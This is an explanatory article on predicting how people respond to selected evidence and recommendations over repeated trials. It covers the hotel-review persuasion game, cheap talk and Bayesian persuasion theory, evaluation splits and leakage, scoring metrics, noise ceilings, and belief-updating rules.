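# Predicting how people respond to recommendations and selected evidence over repeated trials

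## The prediction problem: an adviser, a decision maker and repeated choices

People often base their choices on evidence or advice that another party has selected for them, such as a hotel review, an exhibit in court or a diagnosis that a program suggests. Researchers try to predict what a person will do after seeing the advice, and what the same person will do the next time, once the outcome is known. Most of the data come from laboratory and online games, where the researcher knows what the adviser knew, what the decision maker saw and what each stood to gain. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on the problem, using rather different models.

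The *decision maker* is the person whose choices the researcher wants to predict. The *adviser* is the person or program that selects what the decision maker sees. Economists usually call these two the "receiver" and the "sender", and some computer scientists call the adviser an "expert". A *trial* consists of one message, one choice and, in most studies, feedback on the outcome. A *session* is a run of trials between the same two parties, and its *history* is the messages, choices and outcomes so far. A *game* is the fixed set of roles, actions, information and payoffs, and the same game can be played in many sessions.

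### The hotel game

Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, paired strangers online and gave each a role to keep for ten trials, each about a different hotel. The adviser saw seven Booking.com reviews of the hotel with their scores and sent one to the decision maker, who read the text without the score and chose between taking the hotel and staying at home. The computer then drew one of the seven scores, each equally likely. The decision maker earned the drawn score minus 8 points for taking the hotel and nothing for staying at home. The adviser earned one point whenever the decision maker took the hotel. Both players then saw the choice, the drawn score and the payoffs, even if the decision maker had stayed at home. Each player received a $2.50 fee, and earning more points raised their chance of a $1 bonus.

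A single genuine review can leave out a lot. One Barcelona hotel in the experiment had an average score of 8.11. The adviser could send the decision maker a review from a visitor who gave it 5.8 and complained about the tiny rooftop pool, the smell of fresh paint in the corridor and the price, or one from a visitor who gave it 10 and praised the bed, the shower and the view from the roof terrace.

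*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which a program that follows a fixed rule replaces the human adviser. There are again ten trials and seven reviews per hotel, but the payoffs differ. A hotel counts as good if its seven scores average at least 8, a definition the decision maker does not know. She earns one point for accepting a good hotel or declining a bad one, and nothing otherwise. People played on a phone app with six advisers in turn. To move on to the next adviser, they had to collect between 8 and 10 points, depending on the adviser, in a single run of ten trials. According to the app's store listing, the travel agent profits from every booking, whatever the outcome, and a lottery based on the average rating settles each outcome, but the payoff rule in the paper contains no lottery.

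The two payoff rules teach different lessons. The table applies both to five of the hotels that Apel and colleagues used.

| The hotel's seven scores | Average | Two-person version: average payoff from accepting | Two-person version: draws that pay | Programmed version: points for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3.3, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 5.8, 6.3 | 4.17 | −3.83 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| 5, 5.8, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 8.8, 9.6 | 7.44 | −0.56 | 3 of 7 | 0 |
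| 5.4, 5.8, 7.1, 8.3, 9.2, 10, 10 | 7.97 | −0.03 | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| 5.8, 6.3, 7.5, 8.8, 8.8, 9.6, 10 | 8.11 | +0.11 | 4 of 7 | 1 |
| 6.3, 8.3, 8.8, 9.2, 10, 10, 10 | 8.94 | +0.94 | 6 of 7 | 1 |

In the two-person version, accepting the hotel that averages 7.44 is a poor choice, but it still produces a gain three times in seven. Under the programmed rule, the same choice always earns nothing. That rule also treats the hotels averaging 7.97 and 4.17 the same, although the difference between them matters a good deal when the payoff depends on the drawn score. So a pattern a model learns from one version, such as what people do after a loss, may not hold in the other.

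### Conflicting interests and reputation

The adviser wants the decision maker to accept every hotel, but she wants to accept only some of them. In the set Apel and colleagues used to train their models, six of the ten hotels averaged more than 8. A decision maker who knew the averages would take those six and could expect about 5.9 points over the session, while the adviser would earn 6. If she took all ten, the adviser would earn 10 and she could expect about 0.1. Their interests therefore align on six hotels and conflict on four, and the decision maker cannot tell beforehand which hotels are which.

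If there were only one trial, an adviser with a poor hotel would simply send whichever review was likeliest to bring an acceptance. Repetition puts a price on that. A decision maker who accepts after a glowing review and then sees a draw of 5 has learned something about the adviser too, and the next glowing review may count for less. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, work through the trade-off for a seller of refurbished phones. Admitting that a phone is in bad condition loses a sale today and makes the seller's later claims more valuable. They represent trust as a public score *r* between 0 and 1, which the platform updates after every phone the seller offers, whether or not it sells:

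r(next) = (1 − ρ) · r + ρ · λ

Here ρ sets how fast the score moves. The value of λ is 1 after an honest report of a bad phone and 0 after a false report that someone detects. In every other case λ equals *r*, so the score doesn't change. Suppose the seller lies about half of the bad phones and buyers detect half of the lies. The rises and falls then balance at a score of two thirds, although the seller is honest about only half of the bad phones. In the model, buyers treat the score as the seller's true rate of honesty, and the seller profits from managing it. If buyers instead correct for undetected lies, that profit disappears (in the limit where the score adjusts slowly), and the best policy is to be always honest or always deceptive. The value of a reputation therefore depends on how people interpret a seller's record, which we can only learn from data on people.

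In the hotel game, unlike the phone market, the same decision maker stays for the whole session and gets noisy feedback about the adviser's honesty. An adviser who describes the Barcelona hotel fairly, with a review scored 8.8, still faces a three-in-seven chance of a draw below 8 and may look like a liar. A good reputation also has no use after the tenth trial, and the human advisers did exaggerate more as the trials went by. The main consequence for a forecaster is that identical messages from a long-lived sender may not bring the same response in every period, which is the starting point of *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025). A model therefore needs the history of earlier trials as well as the text of the review.

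### Two theories of strategic advice

In economics, *cheap talk* means messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. For example, a cheap-talk adviser might reveal only that a hotel rates somewhere between 7 and 10. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more informative the equilibrium reporting can be. The theory assumes that the receiver understands the sender's motives and discounts the message by the right amount. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) treats a related game, in which a seller and a human buyer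 meet for 20 rounds, as repeated cheap talk. Its data contain 3,180 yes-or-no decisions by buyers. The hotel adviser has less freedom than a cheap-talk sender, because he can hide most of the truth but must send a review that somebody really wrote.

In Bayesian persuasion, unlike in cheap talk, the sender can commit to how evidence will be gathered and reported. In the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), sender and receiver start from the same prior belief. The sender publicly chooses how to gather evidence and must report whatever turns up, and the receiver updates her belief by Bayes's rule. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who correctly believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths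 of the innocent, so it produces an incriminating result in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication can give the sender a higher payoff. Reputation can sometimes make up for a lack of commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) gives conditions under which a patient sender's best equilibrium payoff in a repeated game approaches what he would get in one-shot Bayesian persuasion.

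An adviser can use something like the prosecutor's trick with hotels. Apel and colleagues analysed a simplified game without history, in which the adviser chooses the messages for all ten hotels at once and the decision maker responds to the score behind each review. If the adviser sends a review scored 9.2 for each of five hotels whose averages run from 6.66 to 9.54, a decision maker who knows this policy does best to accept all five, because together they average 8.46. Similar groupings cover nine of the ten hotels, and only the one averaging 4.17 can't be included in a group worth accepting. The adviser earns 9 points instead of the 6 he would earn under full information, and the decision maker can expect about 4 instead of 5.9.

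Real participants knew neither the set of hotels nor the adviser's policy, and they read prose rather than numbers. The prose is a problem for both theories. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) points out that an economist can rename the messages "good" and "bad" as m₁ and m₂ without changing the analysis. But for a person who has only one paragraph about a hotel, the wording is most of the evidence. The theories are still useful as benchmarks and because they split the problem into two formulas: an *updating rule*, which turns evidence into a revised belief, and a *choice rule*, which turns beliefs and payoffs into the probability of each action. Neither theory was designed to predict a particular person's choice on a particular trial.

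### What the adviser supplies and what one can predict

Advice can consist of only a recommended action, such as "take this hotel" or "convict this defendant". The decision maker then has no reasons to inspect and must go by her own knowledge and her trust in the source. If she acts on the recommendation, correct or not, researchers call it *reliance*. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can replace any scheme of evidence with one that only recommends an action and do equally well, provided the decision maker is a Bayesian who knows the scheme, because she will follow the recommendation. Real people may react differently to "convict" than to the testimony behind it, so a model fitted to one kind of advice may not predict responses to the other.

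When the adviser sends a selected piece of evidence, as in the hotel game, the decision maker has to judge both what the review implies about the hotel and why the adviser sent this review rather than one of the other six.

An adviser may also present evidence on a single question in sequence, so that the decision maker forms a belief in steps. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built such a game from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution reveals its evidence over three rounds, and language models play the court, which decides after each round. The most incriminating items come first in one condition and last in the other. The order does not change the final belief of a Bayesian who has seen all the evidence, but it may change that of someone who clings to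 a first impression. In the hotel game, the ten successive messages concern ten different hotels, so the evidence that builds up from trial to trial is about the adviser.

Studies also differ in what they forecast. The hardest target is a single choice, such as whether this person will accept on trial eight. The person's acceptance rate over several trials is easier to predict. Apel and colleagues set both tasks. Given the first few trials of a session and the review texts still to come, the model predicts either each remaining choice or the share of remaining hotels that the person will take. Suppose six trials have passed and a decision maker then accepts, accepts, declines and accepts. A forecast of accept, decline, accept, accept gets her 75% acceptance rate exactly right but two of her four choices wrong. Shapira and colleagues, working with programmed advisers, predict one choice at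 a time and give the model all earlier trials of the session, so it can use the outcome of trial six to predict trial seven.

Much of the older work on choice prediction tries to forecast a population's rate, the share of people who choose an option when many face the same problem. If 70% accept a certain offer, perhaps seven people in ten always accept it and the others never do, or perhaps everyone accepts it with a probability of 0.7. A forecast of 70% is perfect in both cases. A good enough model could predict every individual's choice in the first case, but in the second, no model's expected accuracy on single choices could exceed 70%, however much data it had.

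The right target depends on how the prediction will be used. A booking platform can forecast revenue from population rates, but to match travellers with hotels it needs predictions about individuals, including how they will respond to sellers they have never met. Shapira and colleagues name both uses and add that a firm could use the same predictions to steer customers into bad purchases. The designer of a decision aid, such as a program that suggests diagnoses, needs to know when a doctor will follow a wrong suggestion, and a high average rate of reliance does not identify those cases. Predictions can also be used to simulate people. Shapira and colleagues put language models in the decision maker's role to produce training data for prediction models, since human choices are slow and expensive to collect. Cheng and colleagues discuss AI developers, who use simulated humans to train language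 models and test the models' safety. They argue that these simulations often cover too little of the range of human behaviour, and compare the result to an attorney who has only practised against rational opponents.

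## What counts as out-of-sample, and what a score has to beat

A flexible model can match past choices almost perfectly by memorising them. Researchers therefore judge it by *out-of-sample prediction*, which means predicting choices not used to fit or tune it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher fits the model on a training set, compares versions of it on a validation set and saves a test set for the final score. If data are scarce, she can use cross-validation, in which she divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. She must also choose what to divide. In a repeated advice game she could divide trials, people, hotels, advisers or whole games, and a model may predict well under one of these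 splits and badly under another.

### What can be new about a test case

Suppose 120 people play the hotel game and a similar game about used phones. In each game, each person plays one ten-trial session with each of six programmed advisers, which makes 14,400 choices in all. The table shows five ways to hold out part of these data.

| What is new | Test set | What the training data still contain | What the score estimates |
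|---|---|---|---|
| Later trials | Last three trials of each person's final session (360 choices) | Everything the same person did before | How well a platform can predict a current customer's next choices |
| Person | All sessions of 24 people (2,880) | The same advisers, items and games | Predictions for a customer who has just signed up |
| Item or message | All trials with a fifth of the hotels and phones (about 2,880) | The same people and advisers | Responses to a hotel that is new to the platform |
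| Adviser | All sessions with one of the six advisers (2,400) | The same people and items, with five other advisers | Responses to a seller with an unfamiliar strategy |
| Game | All phone sessions (7,200) | The same people choosing hotels | Whether patterns in hotel choices carry over to phones |

The fourth row is a *new-adviser test*, which computer scientists also call off-policy evaluation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when someone uses the model before choosing a split. One study may need several splits. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 20% of participants for the final evaluation. It also splits each person's 90 trials in a learning task, fitting on the first 45 and validating on the last 45. Swapping the halves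 would give a second score with little extra work, but it would use later trials to predict earlier ones.

A test can also use new people and new items at once. *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicts how frightening people find an image, divided 148 raters into two groups of 74. It trained on one group's average ratings and tested on the other group's ratings of different images, so no person or image appeared in both sets. Apel and colleagues tested their hotel models on 101 new pairs of players and ten new hotels. But they had matched each new hotel to a training hotel with a similar mean and median score, and the new advisers were online workers with the same incentives as the old ones. Good results on that test would be weak evidence of how well the models would do with a different kind of adviser.

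### Leakage and the number of independent observations

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test, often because the same people appear in both the training and test data. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify whether someone was sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs from 2.56 seconds of smartphone motion data. They had 10,299 records from 30 people. The model got about 2% wrong when they split the records at random, but 7% to 9% wrong when they kept all of a person's records on one side of the split. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a model of the severity of Parkinson's disease did modestly well on a random split of records, but for new patients it did no better than predicting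 the average, because it had mostly learned to recognise individual patients.

Some people accept nearly every hotel, so a model that can identify them could predict their choices well without having learned anything about reviews. That is fine if a platform wants to forecast its current customers' next bookings. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts having the same people in the training and test sets as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with that same overlap.

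Test items can also leak into the training data. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of attempts to recover language from brain signals, cites audits of studies that separated the participants but left the test sentences in the training data. Leakage can also occur between examples from the same session. Apel and colleagues turned each session into ten examples by cutting it after every number of trials from zero to nine. The example cut after trial nine includes the choices that the model has to predict from the example cut after trial five, so a random split of examples would have put test answers in the training data. They avoided this by keeping all ten examples from a pair on the same side of the split.

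Cutting the sessions up also makes the test set look larger than it is. The 101 test sessions become 1,010 examples and 5,555 scored predictions, in which the tenth trial of a session counts ten times and the first trial once. There are still only 101 decision makers. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings: 600 recordings from 30 people are 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between two trials by the same person (here, in whether the model predicts them correctly). If each person contributes *m* trials, then *n* trials are worth about

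n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten trials per person and ρ = 0.1, 1,010 trials are worth about 530. With ρ = 1 they are worth 101. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error is 2.7 percentage points with 1,010 independent trials and 8.4 points with 101.

Cross-validation doesn't remove this uncertainty, and the intervals usually reported with it are too narrow. Across 2,047 datasets, Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that nominal 95% intervals computed from cross-validation contained the right value only 55% of the time. Picking the best of several models by test score inflated the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.040 on average. Rescaling the inputs with the test data included, an error that textbooks warn about, changed it by 0.005 at most. Roth's datasets mostly have independent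 rows, so the sizes of these effects may differ for repeated choices, but splitting by person doesn't prevent this kind of selection. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its results on the same held-out people are fitting it to those people.

### One trial ahead or the whole remaining session

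Shapira and colleagues had their models predict one trial ahead with full feedback, while Apel and colleagues had theirs predict all the remaining trials in the session at once. If a bad draw on trial seven destroys the decision maker's trust, a one-trial-ahead model receives that draw as input before it predicts trial eight, but a model that makes all its predictions after trial five does not.

The difference in difficulty can be large. Take a person who repeats her previous choice with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. The best one-trial-ahead forecast is always "the same again", and it is right 80% of the time. For a choice *k* trials ahead, the same forecast is right with probability

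0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ᵏ

which gives 80%, 68%, 61%, 56% and 54% for the next five trials, or 64% on average. The forecaster knows the person's habits perfectly in both tasks, so the drop from 80% to 64% comes entirely from the missing feedback. The right baseline changes as well. This person accepts half the time in the long run, so a constant guess scores 50%, but a one-trial-ahead model should have to beat "the same again".

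### What the scores measure

*Accuracy* is the share of choices that the model predicts correctly. It needs to be compared with a *constant baseline*, such as the accuracy of always predicting the most common choice. If people accept 73% of hotels, a program that always predicts "accept" is 73% accurate.

*Macro-F1* is meant to expose such a program. For each possible choice, precision is the share of the model's guesses of that choice that are right, and recall is the share of the actual cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

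F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of each choice's F1 score, so "decline" counts as much as "accept" even if it is much rarer. A program that never predicts "decline" gets an F1 of zero for that choice.

*Log loss* applies to models that give probabilities. It is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.69. A single confident mistake can raise the average a lot. *Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, people should accept in about 70% of the cases where the model gives acceptance a 70% probability.

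Suppose that in half of all situations people accept with probability 0.90, and in the other half with probability 0.56. The overall acceptance rate is then 73%. Five forecasters get these scores:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 73% every time and guesses "accept" | 73% | 42% | 0.58 |
| Guesses at random, "accept" 73% of the time | 61% | 50% | none |
| Has the true probabilities and guesses the likelier choice | 73% | 42% | 0.51 |
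| Has the true probabilities but guesses "decline" at 0.56 | 67% | 65% | 0.51 |
| Says 99% and 70% instead of 90% and 56% | 73% | 42% | 0.60 |

The constant forecaster and the one with the true probabilities are equally accurate, because "accept" is the better guess in both kinds of situation, so only log loss separates them. The constant forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since it always predicts 73% and people accept 73% of the time, so calibration alone isn't evidence that a model can distinguish between situations. The last forecaster can distinguish between them but is overconfident, and its log loss is worse than the constant forecaster's.

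A forecaster can get a high macro-F1 even when most of its "decline" guesses are wrong. The fourth forecaster guesses "decline" in situations where people accept 56% of the time, but it gets the highest macro-F1 in the table because 81% of all refusals happen in those situations. Even random guessing beats the constant on this measure. Real data can look similar. In the hotel test set of Apel and colleagues, always guessing "hotel" scores 73.3% on accuracy and 42.3% on macro-F1. A high macro-F1 there means that a model finds some of the refusals, which is useful if one cares about refusals, but it doesn't mean that more of its guesses are right.

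*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects accuracy as a score because it depends only on which action gets the highest predicted probability. It uses likelihood instead, from which log loss is calculated. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) accept log loss for training models but not for evaluating them, partly because its best possible value varies from case to case. In the 0.56 situations above, a perfect forecast has a log loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. They recommend the squared distance between the predicted and observed distributions of choices, which is zero when the two match. This works well when many people face the same situation. In a repeated game with its own history, however, each situation may occur only once. The measure then becomes the Brier score, the squared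 distance between the forecast and a single choice, and its best possible value also varies from case to case.

For acceptance rates, the usual measure is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE):

RMSE = √( average of (predicted rate − actual rate)² )

If four people accept 50%, 70%, 70% and 90% of their remaining hotels, a forecast of 70% for everyone has an RMSE of about 14 percentage points. When most people are close to the average, this constant forecast is hard to beat, and a model can match its RMSE while mispredicting everyone far from the average. Apel and colleagues therefore also sort the rates into four bands (below 25%, 25% to 50%, and so on) and compute macro-F1 over the bands.

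### The noise ceiling

In the worked example, no model can be more than 73% accurate or have an expected log loss below 0.51, because people in the same situation don't always make the same choice. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. Researchers can estimate it for individuals by giving the same person the same problem twice and counting how often the two answers agree.

The highest possible accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate, though, because the second answer is as noisy as the first. If a person accepts with probability *p* each time, independently, her two answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 82% when *p* is 0.90 and 51% when it is 0.56, or 66% on average, well below the 73% that a good model achieves. The average agreement rate, *a*, still limits the highest possible accuracy to between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2, or between 66% and 79% here.

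Sifar and Srivastava ran such a test in *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, using 60 problems from a prediction tournament, each a choice between a safe option and a gamble. Participants answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems came back in the second week and the other half in the third, mixed with new ones. In one experiment, 58 people read the payoffs and probabilities. In the other, 47 people learned about the options by clicking on them to see sample outcomes, for as long as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

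When people read descriptions, the share choosing the gamble on each problem correlated at 0.78 between the first and second weeks and at 0.67 between the first and third. For individuals, Sifar and Srivastava used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Its median was low, at 0.25 in both comparisons, yet models in the tournaments had reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with the choice rates there. Sifar and Srivastava found it suspicious that models could predict people better than people predict themselves, and they suggest that years of competition had fitted the models to the test problems. They propose that a realistic model can explain at most about 60% of the variation in choice rates.

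That limit is probably too low. Each person repeated a different random quarter of the problems in a given week, so each choice rate is based on roughly 15 people and can shift by about 13 percentage points by chance. Rates from larger groups would be steadier and easier to predict. The individual figure has the problem described above. In the worked example, kappa would be only about 0.15, although the best model is right 73% of the time. Overfitting may still be part of the explanation. A standard model fitted to the tournament data reached a correlation of only 0.69 on the new participants, about the same as the repeated choices did.

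The second experiment suggests that some apparent noise comes from differences in the evidence a person saw. Kappa was 0.40 and 0.32 across all the repeated problems, but between 0.73 and 0.78 for those where a person's two rounds of clicking had shown nearly the same difference in average value between the options. A ceiling therefore depends on what one counts as the same situation. In the hotel game, the definition of a situation would have to include the draws the decision maker has seen.

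### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, put a baseline and a ceiling into one ratio:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model that matches the baseline is 0% complete, and one that reaches the ceiling is 100% complete. In the worked example, a model with a log loss of 0.545 would be about half complete. If we used accuracy instead, completeness would be undefined, because the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

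To estimate the lowest achievable error, they use a lookup table that stores the average response to each distinct situation in the training data. Their earlier working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), gives an example with 179 people who each put a cash value on the same 50 lotteries. Guessing a lottery's expected value has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, has an error of 67.38. That sounds poor, but the lookup table only gets down to 65.58, so the theory is 95% complete. The result is very different when people try to imitate a coin and the task is to predict their eighth flip from the first seven. A constant forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25, the best theory 0.2492 and the lookup table 0.2441, which makes the theory 14% complete. (The working paper's introduction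 says 24%, but its table supports 14%.)

The ratio is reliable only if the ceiling is estimated well, and a lookup table needs many observations of every situation to do that. When Fudenberg and colleagues use only a tenth of the coin data, about 17 sequences for each possible opening, the table's error is 0.2592. This is worse than the constant guess, so the ratio is meaningless. With three tenths of the data, the table's error is 0.2479. If the theory's error stayed at 0.2492, the theory would then appear 38% complete. Too little data therefore makes a theory look more complete than it is, because the ceiling appears closer. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that both the model's error and the ceiling require cross-validation.

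The ceiling also depends on how the data are split and which inputs are used. Fudenberg and colleagues split the observations at random, so every lottery in the test data was also in the training data. The table would have no entry for a new lottery. The inputs also included nothing about the person, so prospect theory was 95% complete for a forecaster who can't tell one person from another. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the table's error on the test cases fell from 65.58 to 55.45.

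When a lookup table is impossible, researchers often use a flexible algorithm's score to estimate the best achievable one. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games and split the data by game. They treated a neural network as 100% and random play as 0%. On this scale, Nash equilibrium, the standard theory of fully rational play, was 24% complete, and their best structured model was 97% complete, so it did nearly as well as the network. Liang observes of such comparisons that the algorithm might do better with more data, which would lower every percentage. A high score may also reflect a model's flexibility, and a close fit to real behaviour is weak support for a model that could have fitted almost any pattern. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness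 with *restrictiveness*, a measure of how badly a model fits artificial patterns of behaviour.

All of these methods are hard to apply to repeated advice games. In the training data of Apel and colleagues, there are up to 980 possible histories after one trial (ten hotels, seven reviews, seven draws and two choices), but only 408 sessions. Repeating a session with the same person wouldn't help much, since she might remember the hotels. Researchers can compare a model of these games with constant baselines and other models, but they have no direct measurement of how much better a perfect model would do.

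## How people revise beliefs as evidence arrives

Two people who see the same evidence and face the same payoffs may still choose differently because they update their beliefs by different rules, so it helps a forecaster to know which rule each person uses. Cheng and colleagues use four rules from psychology and economics for the court in their persuasion game. The formulas are simplest with only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence.

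### Four updating rules

Let *p* be the current probability of guilt. The *likelihood ratio* of an item of evidence, *L*, is how many times likelier the item is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Under Bayes's rule, the person multiplies the odds of guilt by *L* to get the Bayesian belief *b*:

b / (1 − b) = L · p / (1 − p)

*Affine distortion* is a weighted average of the Bayesian belief and a reference belief *r*:

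new belief = χ · r + (1 − χ) · b

The weight χ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger χ means a bigger departure from Bayes' rule. If *r* is the person's current belief, she revises it in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule implies, which economists call conservative Bayesianism. If *r* is a fixed belief, such as "most defendants are guilty", each item of evidence also moves her towards that belief.

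*Motivated updating* uses the same average, with the current belief as the reference, but χ is no longer constant. For each item, the person picks the χ that best balances the penalty for departing from Bayes against the comfort of keeping her belief. If both vary quadratically with distance, the best χ is the same for every item and the rule reduces to affine distortion. If the penalty is quadratic but the comfort falls linearly, she ignores small changes and reduces every larger one by a fixed amount.

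*Grether's α-β model* puts exponents on the prior odds and the likelihood ratio:

new odds = (old odds)^α · L^β

Both exponents equal 1 under Bayes's rule. A person infers too little from the evidence when β is below 1 and too much when β is above 1. She gives too little weight to her prior beliefs when α is below 1, an error known as base-rate neglect, and too much when α is above 1.

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.30 and two independent items of evidence each favour guilt 3 to 1. The starting odds are 3 to 7. A Bayesian moves to 9 to 7 and then to 27 to 7, which are probabilities of 0.563 and 0.794. A person with affine distortion towards her current belief, with a weight of 0.5, moves halfway to the Bayesian answer each time. The first item takes her from 0.30 to 0.431. A Bayesian starting from 0.431 would move to 0.695, so the second item takes her to 0.563. The table compares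 the rules for a court that convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

| Updating rule | After the first item | After the second item | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.563 | 0.794 | Convict, convict |
| Affine, weight 0.5 on the current belief | 0.431 | 0.563 | Acquit, convict |
| Motivated, each change 0.1 smaller than the Bayesian one | 0.463 | 0.621 | Acquit, convict |
| Grether, β = 0.5 and α = 1 | 0.426 | 0.563 | Acquit, convict |
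| Grether, α = 0.5 and β = 1 | 0.663 | 0.808 | Convict, convict |

In the last row, α applies at each step, so the person also discounts the first item when the second arrives. If she saw both items at once, she would discount only the prior and end at 0.855. A modeller who uses this rule therefore has to decide what counts as one step.

### What choices can reveal about the rule

All of these rules lead to a conviction after the second item, so only the first verdict can distinguish them, and it separates them into just two groups. The affine rule, Grether's rule with β = 0.5, and this version of motivated updating give one verdict, while base-rate neglect and Bayes give the other.

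Weaker evidence easily distinguishes base-rate neglect from Bayesian updating. With a prior of 0.30 and a single item that favours guilt 2 to 1, a Bayesian reaches 0.462 and acquits, while someone with α = 0.5 reaches 0.567 and convicts. The affine rule and the β rule are harder to distinguish. When both parameters and the conviction threshold are 0.5, each rule leads to conviction after a single item only if the likelihood ratio is at least ((1 − p)/p)², which is 5.4 when the prior p is 0.30. The two rules therefore give the same verdict for every prior and strength of evidence, so verdicts in one-item cases cannot show which of them a person follows.

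Raising the conviction threshold to 0.70 would help distinguish the two rules. An item that favours guilt 100 to 1 would then lead to a conviction under the β rule, which gives 0.811, but not under the affine rule, which gives 0.639 and can't exceed 0.65 after any single item. Conflicting evidence also distinguishes them at the original threshold. If one item favours guilt 27 to 1 and another favours innocence 3 to 1, the court convicts at 0.563 under the β rule, whatever the order. Under the affine rule, it acquits at 0.477 if the incriminating item comes first and convicts at 0.546 if it comes last.

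An adviser can also gain by sending evidence in stages to a conservative Bayesian, though not to a Bayesian. One message can move a conservative Bayesian only so far, but repeated messages can move her further, and she never completely rules anything out (Azrieli and Das, 2026, *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*). Against a Bayesian judge, Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could convict 60% of defendants. If the judge instead gives her current belief a weight of 0.5, the investigation has to be accurate enough to convince a Bayesian that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.70, and the prosecutor convicts only 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The remaining defendants are certainly innocent, but the judge still thinks each of them is guilty with probability 0.15. A second investigation that wrongly incriminates 3% of them adds nearly two percentage points to the conviction rate.

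*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies an adviser who knows the form of the affine rule and tries to learn its weight from a person's actions alone. An action is informative only if different weights would have led to different actions. In the court example, the judge starts each new case at 0.30. If she convicts on evidence that would take a Bayesian to 0.90, she must give the evidence a weight of at least a third. If she acquits on evidence that would take a Bayesian to 0.70, the weight must be below a half. The adviser can keep halving the interval this way, provided the judge never chooses at random and never changes her rule.

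Asking people for their beliefs gives a number for every item instead of a yes or no, but the choice of evidence still matters. After the first item in the table, the affine and β rules' predictions differ by only half a percentage point, far less than the usual scatter in people's answers. After the 100-to-1 item, they differ by 17 points.

### Urn experiments

To compare a person's belief updating with Bayes's rule, a researcher has to know the prior and the likelihood ratio. Bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments, also called urn experiments, supply both. The experimenter picks one of two containers at random with known probabilities, draws some chips or balls from it, and asks the participant which container they came from. No adviser selects the evidence. Experiments on belief updating commonly find that people under-react to new information, as Azrieli and Das note, citing Benjamin's 2019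 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning.

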